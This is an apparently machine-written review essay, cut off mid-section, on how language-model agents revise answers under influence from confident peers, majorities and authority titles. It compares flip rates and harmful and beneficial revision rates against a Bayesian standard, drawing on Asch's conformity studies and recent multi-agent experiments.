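# Deference of Language-Model Agents to Confident Peers and Authority-Labelled Roles

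## Deference between agents and when it is justified

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model given instructions, and often tools such as a web browser, to carry out a task or take part in an exchange. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one job. One agent may write a program while another reviews it, or five may answer the same question and then discuss their answers.

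Language-model agents often change their answers after reading a peer's. This is deference when the change comes from the peer's supposed identity or apparent certainty, and conformity when the agent is matching other agents' answers, most often those of a majority. Neither is a fault in itself, since an agent that never changed its answers would gain nothing from having peers.

### How a peer's answer and a role reach an agent

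Agents interact only through text. The software copies one agent's answer into the context that another agent reads before answering. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) represents this as a probability distribution over answers given a context, which at first holds only the question and later also includes the peers' responses. All the agents in this set-up use the same model and share a single distribution, so they differ only in what each has read.

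The peers in a deference experiment need not be real. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had a model answer a question alone and then showed it messages from six invented colleagues, with first names drawn from a pool and sentences from templates. In their sample prompt, Mary chooses option B and Jack, who has "team leader" in brackets after his name, chooses C. The only model running was the receiving agent, which reads the messages and may change its answer.

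An agent gets its role from a role prompt, which tells the model which role it holds and what that role does. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that depend on such roles. ChatDev and MetaGPT, which write software, have a chief technology officer, a programmer and a product manager, while AutoGen, a more general framework, has a commander and a writer. A role prompt can be very short. Choi and colleagues turned a "General Public" agent into a judge or an expert by changing only the role name. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) made a model a member of "Group Blue" with one sentence in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads first. Developers report better results with roles than without them, so role prompts do have effects, but agents with different roles are often the same trained model.

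### Flip rate, harmful revision and beneficial revision

The simplest measure of influence is the flip rate, the share of cases in which an agent changes its answer after seeing peers. Cho and colleagues score each case 1 if the second answer differs from the first and 0 if it does not, then average over all agents and questions. Qu and colleagues call the same quantity the revision rate, and add two measures that take account of the truth:

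- The harmful revision rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong.
- The beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct.

The flip rate does not distinguish deference to correct peers from deference to wrong ones. Mistral-7B, one of the four small open models that Qu and colleagues tested, changed 70.3% of its answers when all six peers were right and 68.5% when all six were wrong. A model that changes its answer also does not always adopt the peers' answer. With six correct peers, Mistral-7B corrected only 39.9% of its initially wrong answers, so at least 30 of the 70.3 percentage points were changes to something other than the right answer, which every peer had given.

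Qwen2.5-7B, another of the four, almost always followed its peers. It corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when the peers were right and gave up 95.5% of its correct ones when they were wrong. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, had earlier reported similar rates, 98.7% and 95.3%, for the older Qwen2-7B. They noted that conformity to correct peers can be useful. For a model like this, whether deference does harm depends on whether its peers are right.

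Even the two separate rates do not settle the matter, because they apply to different piles of questions. If an agent starts with a share *c* of its answers correct, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *c*) × beneficial rate − *c* × harmful rate.

If peers lead an agent to correct 30% of its wrong answers (the beneficial rate) and abandon 10% of its right ones (the harmful rate), an agent that was right half the time gains 10 percentage points of accuracy. An agent that was right 80% of the time loses 2 points, despite the higher beneficial rate, because it has many more right answers to lose. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder, which limits how much any peer can help. They therefore measured both rates against a baseline of divided peers, and still found that unanimous wrong peers swayed the models more than unanimous right ones.

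### The standard from Bayes' rule

These measures judge a revision by its outcome. Whether the agent was right to make it, given what it knew at the time, is a separate matter, and Bayes' rule supplies the usual standard. The rule tells a reasoner how far to shift a belief on new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the agent's odds on an answer before it hears from the peer. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the peer's report if that answer is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true.

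Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and an agent is 70% sure of A, so its prior odds are 7 to 3. A peer that is right 80% of the time now reports B. The peer would report B 20% of the time if A were true and 80% of the time if B were true, so the likelihood ratio is 20 to 80, or 1/4. Multiplying 7/3 by 1/4 gives odds of 7 to 12. The agent's belief in A falls to 7/19, or about 37%, so it should switch to B. If the peer is right only 60% of the time, the ratio is 40 to 60 and the odds become 14 to 9. Belief in A then falls to about 61%, so the agent should keep its answer.

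| How often the peer is right | Likelihood ratio for A when the peer reports B | Belief in A afterwards | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7/3 | 84% | A |
| 50% | 1 | 70% | A |
| 60% | 2/3 | 61% | A |
| 70% | 3/7 | 50% | either |
| 80% | 1/4 | 37% | B |
| 90% | 1/9 | 21% | B |

In the table, switching becomes justified when the source's reliability passes 70%, the agent's own starting confidence. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) gives the general rule that an agent should switch if and only if the source's reliability exceeds its initial confidence in its own answer. A source that is right 75% of the time should therefore overturn a belief held at 70% but not one held at 80%. The same threshold holds for questions with more than two options if the agent spreads its remaining doubt evenly over the other options and the source spreads its errors evenly too.

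So no single flip rate is correct. An agent that is often unsure and has peers that are usually right should flip frequently. The standard also covers changes that are not flips, such as the fall from 70% to 61%. *BASIL* (2025) describes a test of this kind, which elicits a model's probabilities before and after it sees evidence and compares the second with the one that Bayes' rule derives from the first. Because such a test starts from the model's own prior, a model that is 95% sure of a falsehood and ignores a good peer may still pass.

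*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), a study of how models respond to users' objections, distinguishes pressure messages, which only assert disagreement, from evidence messages, which add new information such as a reference note. A peer's bare answer doesn't fit neatly into either category. It contains no argument, but it is evidence if the peer worked on the question separately and has a known track record, which determines how much weight the answer deserves. If the receiving agent doesn't know how often the peer is right, it has to guess at that weight, and the peer's title and tone can influence the guess.

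### What a title, a tone or a second voice is worth

In the Bayesian calculation, a title matters only through the accuracy of those who hold it. If senior reviewers are right 80% of the time on some kind of question and other peers 60% of the time, then in the example above, whether the agent switches should depend on the label "senior reviewer". If both groups are right 60% of the time, the label should make no difference. Confidence likewise matters only through how often a peer is right when it sounds that sure. Yang and Yeung wrote test cases that separate rank from reliability. In one, a senior expert has an audited accuracy of 50% on similar cases. The expert's report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it deserves no weight, while a report from an anonymous commenter with an audited accuracy of 90% deserves a lot.

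Models have done badly at the related task of judging news sources. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, assume that a model should update more for a more reliable source. They asked models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news outlet gave a different figure, and recorded how far the answer moved. The 132 outlets varied separately in reliability and popularity. Across 13 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the size of the update tracked reliability hardly better than chance. Popularity had about twice as much effect, but both effects were small. Newer and larger models were no better at telling sources apart. The study tested news outlets rather than agents, but an outlet's popularity is like an agent's job title in that both are easy to recognize and only loosely related to accuracy.

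The calculation also assumes that reports are independent. The peer that is right 60% of the time left belief in A at 61%. If a second such peer independently gives the same answer, belief in A falls to 51%, and a third lowers it to 41%, so three such peers can justify a switch even though one cannot. But if the second peer is a copy that makes the same errors as the first, its report is certain given the first. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and belief in A stays at 61% however many copies repeat the answer.

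Agents that run on one model come uncomfortably close to this. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models, of 3 to 72 billion parameters, to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied from one answer to the next. The common part dominated, and the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at about 0.91. For *N* answers whose errors correlate at ρ, the equivalent number of independent answers is

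*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

which for thirty answers comes to 1.1. Thirty answers from different models, with a correlation of 0.59, would be worth 1.65.

Panels of models that grade other models' work do somewhat better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes. It reports that all nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is worth 3.5 independent votes, even when it is unanimous. The discount depends on the task and the models, but in all three cases an agent that gave every vote full weight would badly overrate a majority.

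### Ideas borrowed from research on people

Most experiments on deference between agents adapt designs from social psychology, especially Solomon Asch's line-judgement studies. In these studies, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), a student sat among a group of apparent fellow subjects and said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. The others were accomplices, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging the lines alone err less than 1% of the time, but under this pressure 123 subjects went along with the majority in 36.8% of their choices. About a quarter of the subjects never did. A single opponent had little effect, but the error rate rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three. Larger majorities added little more.

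In Asch's experiments, a single truthful partner cut subjects' errors by three quarters. Papers on language models often quote slightly different figures, with conformity falling from about 32% to about 5.5% when the subject has one ally. Soffer and colleagues take these figures from Asch's 1951 report. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated the basic effect in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid subjects for correct answers.

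Subjects in Asch's conformity experiments had some reason to yield to the group. If everyone present had been honest, independent and right 99% of the time, one contrary answer would have cancelled out the subject's own judgement, and a second would have far outweighed it. On this reading, the subjects' mistake was to trust a group that had agreed on its answers beforehand.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes informational influence, which is accepting what another person says as evidence about reality, from normative influence, which is conforming to another's expectations. Bayes' rule can justify only informational influence. To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard put some subjects behind partitions, where each pressed a button instead of speaking. Over 24 trials with a false majority, subjects made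 an average of 7.1 errors face to face and 5.9 in the anonymous setting. When anonymous subjects believed that they belonged to a team competing for theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.5, even though the prize was for accuracy. When subjects wrote down their own judgement before hearing the others, the average fell below 2. Experiments on agents often include a similar condition, since the agent's first answer stays in the text it rereads before giving its second.

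Studies of titles draw on a classification of power that John French and Bertram Raven published in 1959. Choi and colleagues use three of its five types. Legitimate power comes from a formal position (judge, foreman, management), referent power from respect or personal appeal (supervisor, leader, mentor), and expert power from specialised knowledge (specialist, expert, attorney). The sorting is debatable, because a supervisor surely holds a formal position too. The types bear differently on the Bayesian standard, since only expert power is a claim to be right more often. A judge's legitimate power is a right to decide, and an agent can carry out a judge's ruling without believing it is correct.

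## Experiments that vary how confident a peer appears

Cho and colleagues tested whether agents give way most when they are unsure of their own answer and their peer seems confident. Their main experiment paired one receiving agent with one scripted peer. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, and answered 19,417 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Three have correct answers: MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects, GPQA-Diamond graduate-level science and ARC-Challenge school science. The other three involve opinions or judgements. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA draw on public surveys, and Social IQA covers everyday social situations.

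The researchers recorded the probability the agent gave each option when answering alone, and used these probabilities to choose the peer's answer. The peer gave the agent's first choice, its second choice, an option sampled according to the probabilities, or the option the agent had rated least likely. The agent then read that "Agent A" thought this was the answer, and chose again. The table gives the flip rates.

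| Peer's answer | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | ARC-Challenge | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA | Social IQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's first choice | 3% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Agent's second choice | 51% | 58% | 9% | 61% | 69% | 16% | 48% |
| Random answer | 31% | 40% | 4% | 55% | 60% | 9% | 33% |
| Agent's least likely answer | 25% | 37% | 4% | 52% | 56% | 9% | 29% |

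The averages mostly reflect MMLU-Pro, which supplies 62% of the questions. If the six benchmarks counted equally, the flip rate for a peer backing the second choice would be 44%. Results also vary more between benchmarks than between peers. On ARC-Challenge, where the agent alone was right 93% of the time, it rarely changed its answer. On the survey questions, it switched more than half the time to the option it had rated least likely.

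GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of GPT-4.1, all released by April 2025, behaved similarly. Their average flip rates ranged from 33% to 47% when the peer backed the second choice and from 22% to 34% when it backed the least likely one.

Following the peer made the agent less accurate. On the three factual benchmarks, the agent was right 49% of the time alone, 45% after a peer backed its second choice, and 48% after a peer backed its least likely answer. Some loss was almost inevitable, because Cho and colleagues chose the peer's answer by how probable the agent found it, regardless of whether it was true, and a model's second choice is right less often than its first. The most persuasive peers were therefore bound to reduce accuracy the most, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of peers that work out their own answers.

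### Perceived confidence is the reader's own probability

Agents changed their answers most often when they had given their own answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. Cho and colleagues call these two probabilities the agent's self-confidence and the peer's "perceived confidence".

The second label, perceived confidence, is the probability the agent gave the peer's answer before the message arrived, so it measures how plausible the answer looked to the agent. The peer gave no sign of how sure it was, and a hesitant peer and an emphatic one would have the same perceived confidence if they picked the same option. The label is easy to misread, and the paper adds to the confusion by saying that flips peak when agents "perceive peers as confident" and by citing research on people who express certainty.

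The pattern can be read as a result about plausibility, in which case it is what Bayes' rule predicts for an agent that gives every peer the same weight. Suppose a peer's report always multiplies the odds on its answer by 4. An agent that gave option A 50% and option B 40% starts with odds of 5 to 4 on A. After a peer reports B, the odds are 5 to 16, so the agent switches. An agent that gave A 90% and B 5% starts at 18 to 1 and ends at 4.5 to 1, so it keeps its answer. Neither agent has to detect how certain the peer is. The experiment is good evidence that agents switch more readily when they only slightly preferred their original answer, but it provides no evidence about how they respond to a confident tone.

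Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, found that the agent's own confidence played the same role in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. The models started out more confident on questions where they never gave in to a unanimous wrong group than on questions where they gave in at least once. Llama 3 also conformed more in subjects it knew less well, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

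### Degrees, jobs and fields of expertise

Cho and colleagues also tried to change the peer's standing directly by adding a short description of the peer. The peer always backed the agent's second choice, so the baseline is the 48% flip rate for a peer with no description.

| Description of the peer | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 51% |
| College degree | 48% |
| High school diploma | 46% |
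| Employer | 54% |
| Employee | 52% |
| Expert in the question's field | 55% |
| Expert in another field | 48% |

These gaps are small, and the averages hide some odd behaviour. On MMLU-Pro, a peer with a graduate degree (50%) had no more influence than a peer with no description (51%), while a peer with a high school diploma had less (44%). The agent discounted the less educated peer rather than deferring to the more educated one. On the survey questions, any mention of schooling increased the peer's influence. Even a high school diploma raised the flip rate on OpinionQA from 61% to 71%.

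Employers had more influence than employees on the factual benchmarks overall, but less on the two survey benchmarks: 71% for employers and 74% for employees on OpinionQA, and 77% and 79% on GlobalOpinionQA. Employers still had more influence on Social IQA, so the exception does not cover all opinion questions. Both jobs raised the average flip rate above the baseline, which suggests that some of the effect comes from having any description.

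Expertise is the most interesting case because an agent has good reason to listen to an expert. Only MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond sort their questions by field. On those two benchmarks, the flip rate was 51% with a peer who had no description, 55% with an expert in the question's field, and 48% with an expert in the wrong field. On GPQA-Diamond alone, the rates for the two kinds of expert were 72% and 46%. Telling them apart would ordinarily be useful to an agent, but it didn't help here because both gave the same answers. Accuracy on the two benchmarks fell from about 45% to 40% with either kind of expert.

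The paper's figure of 74% accuracy on ARC-Challenge after an employer's message looks like a misprint. Accuracy was 93% before the message and the agent changed only 10% of its answers, so accuracy could not have fallen below 83%.

How peers were presented mattered at least as much as their credentials. When the researchers showed the agent several peers, some agreeing with it and some not, adding the peers' reasons raised the flip rate on factual questions to 30%, from 21% or 22% without reasons. Listing the dissenters first also made flips more common. In another test, five agents answered 500 uncertain MMLU-Pro questions and then read each other's answers. The flip rate was 63% when the agents saw peers with graduate degrees and written reasons, with dissenters listed first, and 36% when they saw peers with high school diplomas and no reasons, with supporters listed first.

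The group did better in the more persuasive arrangement, where all five agents ended on the right answer for 29% of questions, against 16% in the less persuasive one. The peers' answers were real this time and came with reasons, so following them could help. Because the test changed everything at once, we can't tell how much the degrees contributed, but I would guess very little.

 

Telling the agents to be agreeable or stubborn had almost no effect by comparison, and the flip rate on MMLU-Pro stayed at 55% in both cases.

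### Confident and hesitant wording

Zhu and colleagues varied how sure the peers sounded. Each model joined a scripted conversation in which one to nine other participants had already given the same wrong answer. The participants spoke in one of four tones. In the plain tone they gave only the answer, such as "Kings" to a question about Cambridge colleges. In the neutral tone they said things like "I think it is Kings", in the confident tone "I am sure it is Kings", and in the uncertain tone "I guess it's Kings". The test used only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, so whenever it conformed, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

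Confident wording increased conformity in all four models. Uncertain wording reduced it in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, as one would hope, but increased it in Mistral and Qwen2. The neutral tone, which uses phrases like "I think", also produced more conformity than the plain tone in every model, even though such phrases add no certainty and arguably reduce it. Some of the apparent effect of confidence may therefore come from conversational phrasing. The paper plots these effects as curves without giving their sizes, so their directions are more useful than any comparison of their strength.

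A newer experiment controls the peer's answer more tightly. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested eight open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. The prompt showed each model a claim, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, and a probability that the model had supposedly given for it. The prompt then reported another participant's probability in one of four wordings. The neutral version gave only the estimate. The assertive version described the participant as highly confident and had it say it was certain, while the hedged version described it as unsure and had it say it was guessing. The fourth version was neutral but long, to check whether length alone made a difference.

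Dhayalkar measured the weight that the model gave to the peer as

λ = (new probability − old probability) / (peer's probability − old probability).

A model that starts at 20%, is shown a peer's estimate of 80% and moves to 50% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the model's estimate did not change, and a negative weight means it moved away from the peer's. Depending on the model, 5% to 24% of updates had negative weights. Some of these may have little to do with the peer, since the models also changed their estimates when they were only prompted to reconsider.

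Wording changed the average weight for most of the models. The paper quantifies the effect only through simulations in which 10,000 agents exchange estimates for 30 rounds, following the measured responses. The simulated Qwen2.5-7B agents ended with an average belief in the claims of 0.76 with neutral wording, 0.73 with long neutral wording, 0.49 with hedged wording and 0.48 with assertive wording. In five of the eight models, assertive and hedged wording both left the group less convinced than neutral wording did, while long neutral wording produced results closer to those of neutral wording.

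Those end points don't measure degrees of deference, because they average over true, false and uncertain claims, and small shifts in each exchange build up over 30 rounds. Dhayalkar checked the method against groups of 12 real agents, but only with neutral wording. The results do rule out a simple scale on which hedging reduces a peer's influence and certainty increases it.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare wrong answer with the same answer plus an assertion that it was correct. A single peer supplied the message, and the prompt told the receiving agent that its previous answer had been the correct option. The 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had already proved easy to mislead, so the rates of switching answers are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

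| Receiving model | Adopted the bare wrong answer | Adopted it when the peer asserted it was correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 23.4% | 37.8% |

The assertion made no detectable difference to GPT-4o, perhaps because the model already changed its answer so often when shown only the peer's bare answer. In a December 2025 version of Qwen3-Plus, the assertion raised adoption of the peer's answer by 14 points, although it gave no new reason to switch.

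Qu and colleagues found that a receiving agent's own confidence fell most when none of its six peers committed to an answer. A group's doubt may make the agent doubt its own answer too, which could explain why some models conformed more to hesitant groups.

### Stated accuracy in place of tone

In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, figures for how often a peer was right. The study did not vary how confident the peers sounded, although it sometimes appears alongside work on confident peers. It recorded confidence only for the agent receiving the peers' advice.

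Each model had to choose between two options, such as appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, that were equally likely at the start. It received one clue of its own, such as a symptom, and the decisions of one to three advisers, labelled as humans or AIs. The prompt stated the same accuracy for the clue and each adviser, which was 55% in a legal case, 66.7% in the medical case and 70% in an investment decision.

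This design has a known right answer. By Bayes' rule, a source with accuracy *q* should multiply the odds on its option by *q*/(1 − *q*). The researchers estimated a weight *w* for each kind of source, so that the odds actually changed by

(*q*/(1 − *q*))^*w*.

A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule. A lower weight means the models underused the source, and a higher weight means they overused it. The last column below shows how accurate the advisers would have to be to justify their weight.

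| Scenario | Stated accuracy | Weight on own clue | Weight on human advisers | Weight on AI advisers | Accuracy that would justify the advisers' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 65% |

Zhong and colleagues interpret the legal result as a switch to something like normative influence, in which the models follow the crowd when information is poor. The last column suggests a less dramatic reading, that the models responded to the stated accuracies in the right direction but not strongly enough. Stated accuracies ran from 55% to 70%, while the models acted as though they ran from 58% to 65%. On such weak evidence, a weight of 1.55 amounts to treating a 55% adviser as a 58% one.

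That reading doesn't explain why the models gave the advisers more weight than their own clue in the legal case, although both had the same stated accuracy. When the evidence was exactly balanced, the models sided with their own clue only 40% of the time, compared with 54% in the medical case and 61% in the investment case. Each level of accuracy was used in only one scenario, so the cause could be the low accuracy or something about the legal scenario, such as how convincing its clues sounded. Running all three accuracies in all three scenarios would separate these explanations.

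The models treated human and AI advisers almost identically. When the combined evidence favoured one option by 80% or more, the models chose it at least 98% of the time.

### What stated confidence is worth as evidence

Hao and colleagues collected data on how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Five GPT-4o agents each answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions alone and rated their certainty from 0 to 100. Of the 24,500 answers, 75.1% were correct.

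| First-round confidence | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 99.45 | 97.20 |
| Probability of the answer it gave | 91.69 | 87.14 |

Taken literally, a confidence of 97.20 means odds of about 35 to 1 that the answer is right, but that figure is an average over answers that were all wrong. Across all the answers, right and wrong, the odds of being right were about 3 to 1. The rule that an agent should switch when its source is more reliable than its own confidence is of little use if both sides report figures like these, because the decision then depends on a difference of a point or two near the top of the scale.

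Stated confidence varied more among wrong answers than among right ones, with a standard deviation of 6.6 against 2.2, so an unusually low rating probably signals a higher risk of error. To use the ratings, the receiving agent would need to know how often the peer is right at each one. As a hypothetical example, if a peer reports 100 for 80% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a report of 100 has a likelihood ratio of 4/3 and raises a 75% chance of being right to 80%. Any lower report has a ratio of 1/2 and reduces the chance to 60%, which is a larger change.

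None of the experiments on tone gave the receiving agent this kind of track record. Without one, giving a confident peer slightly more weight would be a reasonable guess. A 14-point rise in wrong answers after an unsupported assertion is harder to defend, at least until training has brought models' stated confidence closer to their accuracy.

An agent's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether it will keep its answer. On questions where the five agents in Hao and colleagues' study disagreed, those that kept their answer when reconsidering alone but then adopted a peer's had started with an average confidence rating of 96.70, compared with 97.37 for those that never changed. The probabilities the model assigned to its answers differed a little more, at 85.78 and 88.62. This link looks weaker than the one Cho and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found, and the timing of the measurement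 may explain why. Those two studies measured the model's probabilities before it had written any reasoning, while Hao and colleagues measured them afterwards, when the reasoning it had written for its answer left little room for doubt.

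## Experiments that give peers titles and credentials

Qu and colleagues compared how agreement among peers and a title attached to one of them each influence the receiving agent. They tested four open models from 2024 (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Four reasoning tasks, such as working out who holds which object after a series of swaps, supplied 1,000 of the questions. The other 1,500 came from MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

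Each model answered before and after reading one line from each of six invented peers, who gave no reasons. In the split condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In one unanimous condition all six gave the right answer, and in the other all six gave the same wrong answer. The researchers ran each condition once without titles and once with one peer holding a title they drew from a pool of five: team leader, research director, senior expert, department head and principal investigator.

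### Agreement among six peers

When peers had no titles, harmful revision rose from 15.6% with split peers to 62.9% with unanimous wrong peers. Unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision from 32.7% to 51.5%. Results differed greatly among the four models.

| Model | Harmful revision, split peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, split peers | Beneficial revision, all right |
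|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, because wrong peers added 47 points and right peers only 19. But their baseline, the split condition, already favors the right answer by two votes, with three for it and no more than one for any wrong answer. Unanimous right peers extend that lead to six, a change of four votes, while unanimous wrong peers turn it into a deficit of six, a change of eight.

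The choice of baseline matters a great deal for Qwen2.5-7B, which followed right and wrong unanimous peers almost equally often. Measured from the split condition, wrong peers added 91 points and right peers 43, because the split peers had already led the model to correct more than half of its errors. In Mistral-7B, right peers added more than wrong ones, 16 points compared with 10. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B fit the paper's conclusion. Harmful revision under wrong peers exceeded beneficial revision under right peers in three of the four models.

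When all six peers said they were unsure and offered no answer, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still changed 44% of their answers, while Qwen2.5-7B changed 7% and Gemma-2-9B 9%. This condition is the closest the study has to a control, and it suggests that a large share of the flips by Mistral and Llama had little to do with what the peers chose.

When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, models whose own answer was already wrong switched to the peers' answer in 56.8% of cases. When peers were split and had no shared wrong answer, models switched from one wrong answer to another in only 20.7% of such cases. This matters for any system that takes a vote afterwards, because agents that started with different wrong answers end up giving the same one.

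### One title among six peers

Adding a title had a much smaller effect than changing how many peers agreed. When peers were split, giving one of them a title raised the rate of harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the rate of beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each model.

| Model | Harmful revision, split peers | Beneficial revision, split peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, all right |
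|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.7 | −8.0 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | +3.9 | −1.1 | +2.7 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.5 | −0.4 | +5.6 | +8.7 |
| All four | +5.0 | −2.3 | +2.1 | +2.5 |

The rise in harmful revision among split peers is the most consistent result. It appears in all four models and all seven tasks, where it ranges from 2 to 7 points. The fall in beneficial revision comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5-7B. These effects are modest, close to the seven points that Cho and colleagues got by calling a peer an expert in the question's field. Qu and colleagues note that with around 100,000 rows of data nearly any difference is statistically significant, so the size of an effect is more informative than its *p*-value.

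The published rates combine cases in which the titled peer was right with cases in which it was wrong. A title may have done net harm because an agent that is already right, and sees three peers agree with it, gains little if one of them is a research director, while a research director who disagrees gives it a new reason to abandon its correct answer.

The rates also combine all five titles, so they can't show whether the models gave more weight to a "senior expert", whose title implies knowledge, than to a "department head".

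### Counting titles and counting heads

In a second test, Qu and colleagues varied the number of titled peers from one to five and measured how often a model switched to the answer those peers backed. Increasing the number from one to five raised this rate by about 30 percentage points when the titled peers were right and about 28 when they were wrong. The researchers present this as evidence that models defer more when more peers have titles, whether or not those peers are right.

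The design doesn't support that reading, because every titled peer backs the same answer and every untitled peer backs the opposing one. With one titled peer, the titled answer has one vote against five, and with five titled peers it has five against one. A model that ignored the titles would still switch more often as the majority grew.

The appendix does not separate the two explanations. It gives the changes in the models' stated confidence for each number of titles, but that number rises with the head count. The regressions have the same problem because they use the number of titles, its square, or a log ratio, all of which rise with the head count.

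The experiment contains a suitable comparison, which the paper doesn't report. In one version of each question, three titled peers back the right answer and three untitled peers back a wrong one. In another version, the peers backing the wrong answer have the titles instead. The vote is tied in both versions, so a difference in how often the model ends on the right answer would have to come from the titles.

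In a later experiment, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026, *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*) kept the number of peers at six. The same four models wrote answers of one to three sentences instead of choosing an option. The peers all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly between the two, and in half of the trials one peer had a title. A classifier estimated the probability that the model's final answer supported the wrong claim. These are the averages for TruthfulQA, where the average with no peers was 0.142.

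| Peers | No title | One title |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| Three right, three wrong | 0.178 | 0.171 |
| All wrong | 0.255 | 0.397 |

The 14-point rise in the last row is good evidence that a title can have its own effect, since all six peers backed the same answer with and without the title. The rise is far larger than the 2 points Qu and colleagues found on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions, where unanimous wrong peers had already overturned 62% of the right answers, leaving fewer for a title to overturn. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-9B still had many right answers left to overturn in the multiple-choice test, and a title had no effect on it.

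Language models, including the same four, also graded the written answers, and their ratings showed a smaller decline. A title lowered the average rating by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a five-point scale, although that average presumably includes the trials in which the peers were right or divided. Titles may matter even less in live groups. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that agents randomly labelled "instructor" did not come to dominate their "students".

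### Domain experts, friends and other models

"Domain expert" is a stronger claim to knowledge than "team leader", and it had larger effects. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, all released by August 2025. The 900 yes/no questions came in equal parts from BoolQ (questions about short passages), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgements).

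The prompt included a sentence in the user's voice, such as a statement that the user had asked nine domain experts and all of them answered no. Other versions replaced the experts with friends or other language models, and the number of sources was one, three, five or nine. Whatever the source, its answer was right half the time. The table shows how often the models' answers matched a wrong answer from nine unanimous sources.

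| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models | Errors with no advice, range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

The last column matters because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that would have answered wrongly on its own is counted as following the wrong advice. After allowing for this, nine other models swayed only about 4% to 6% of the BoolQ answers, while nine experts swayed about a quarter. Friends had almost exactly as much influence as other models.

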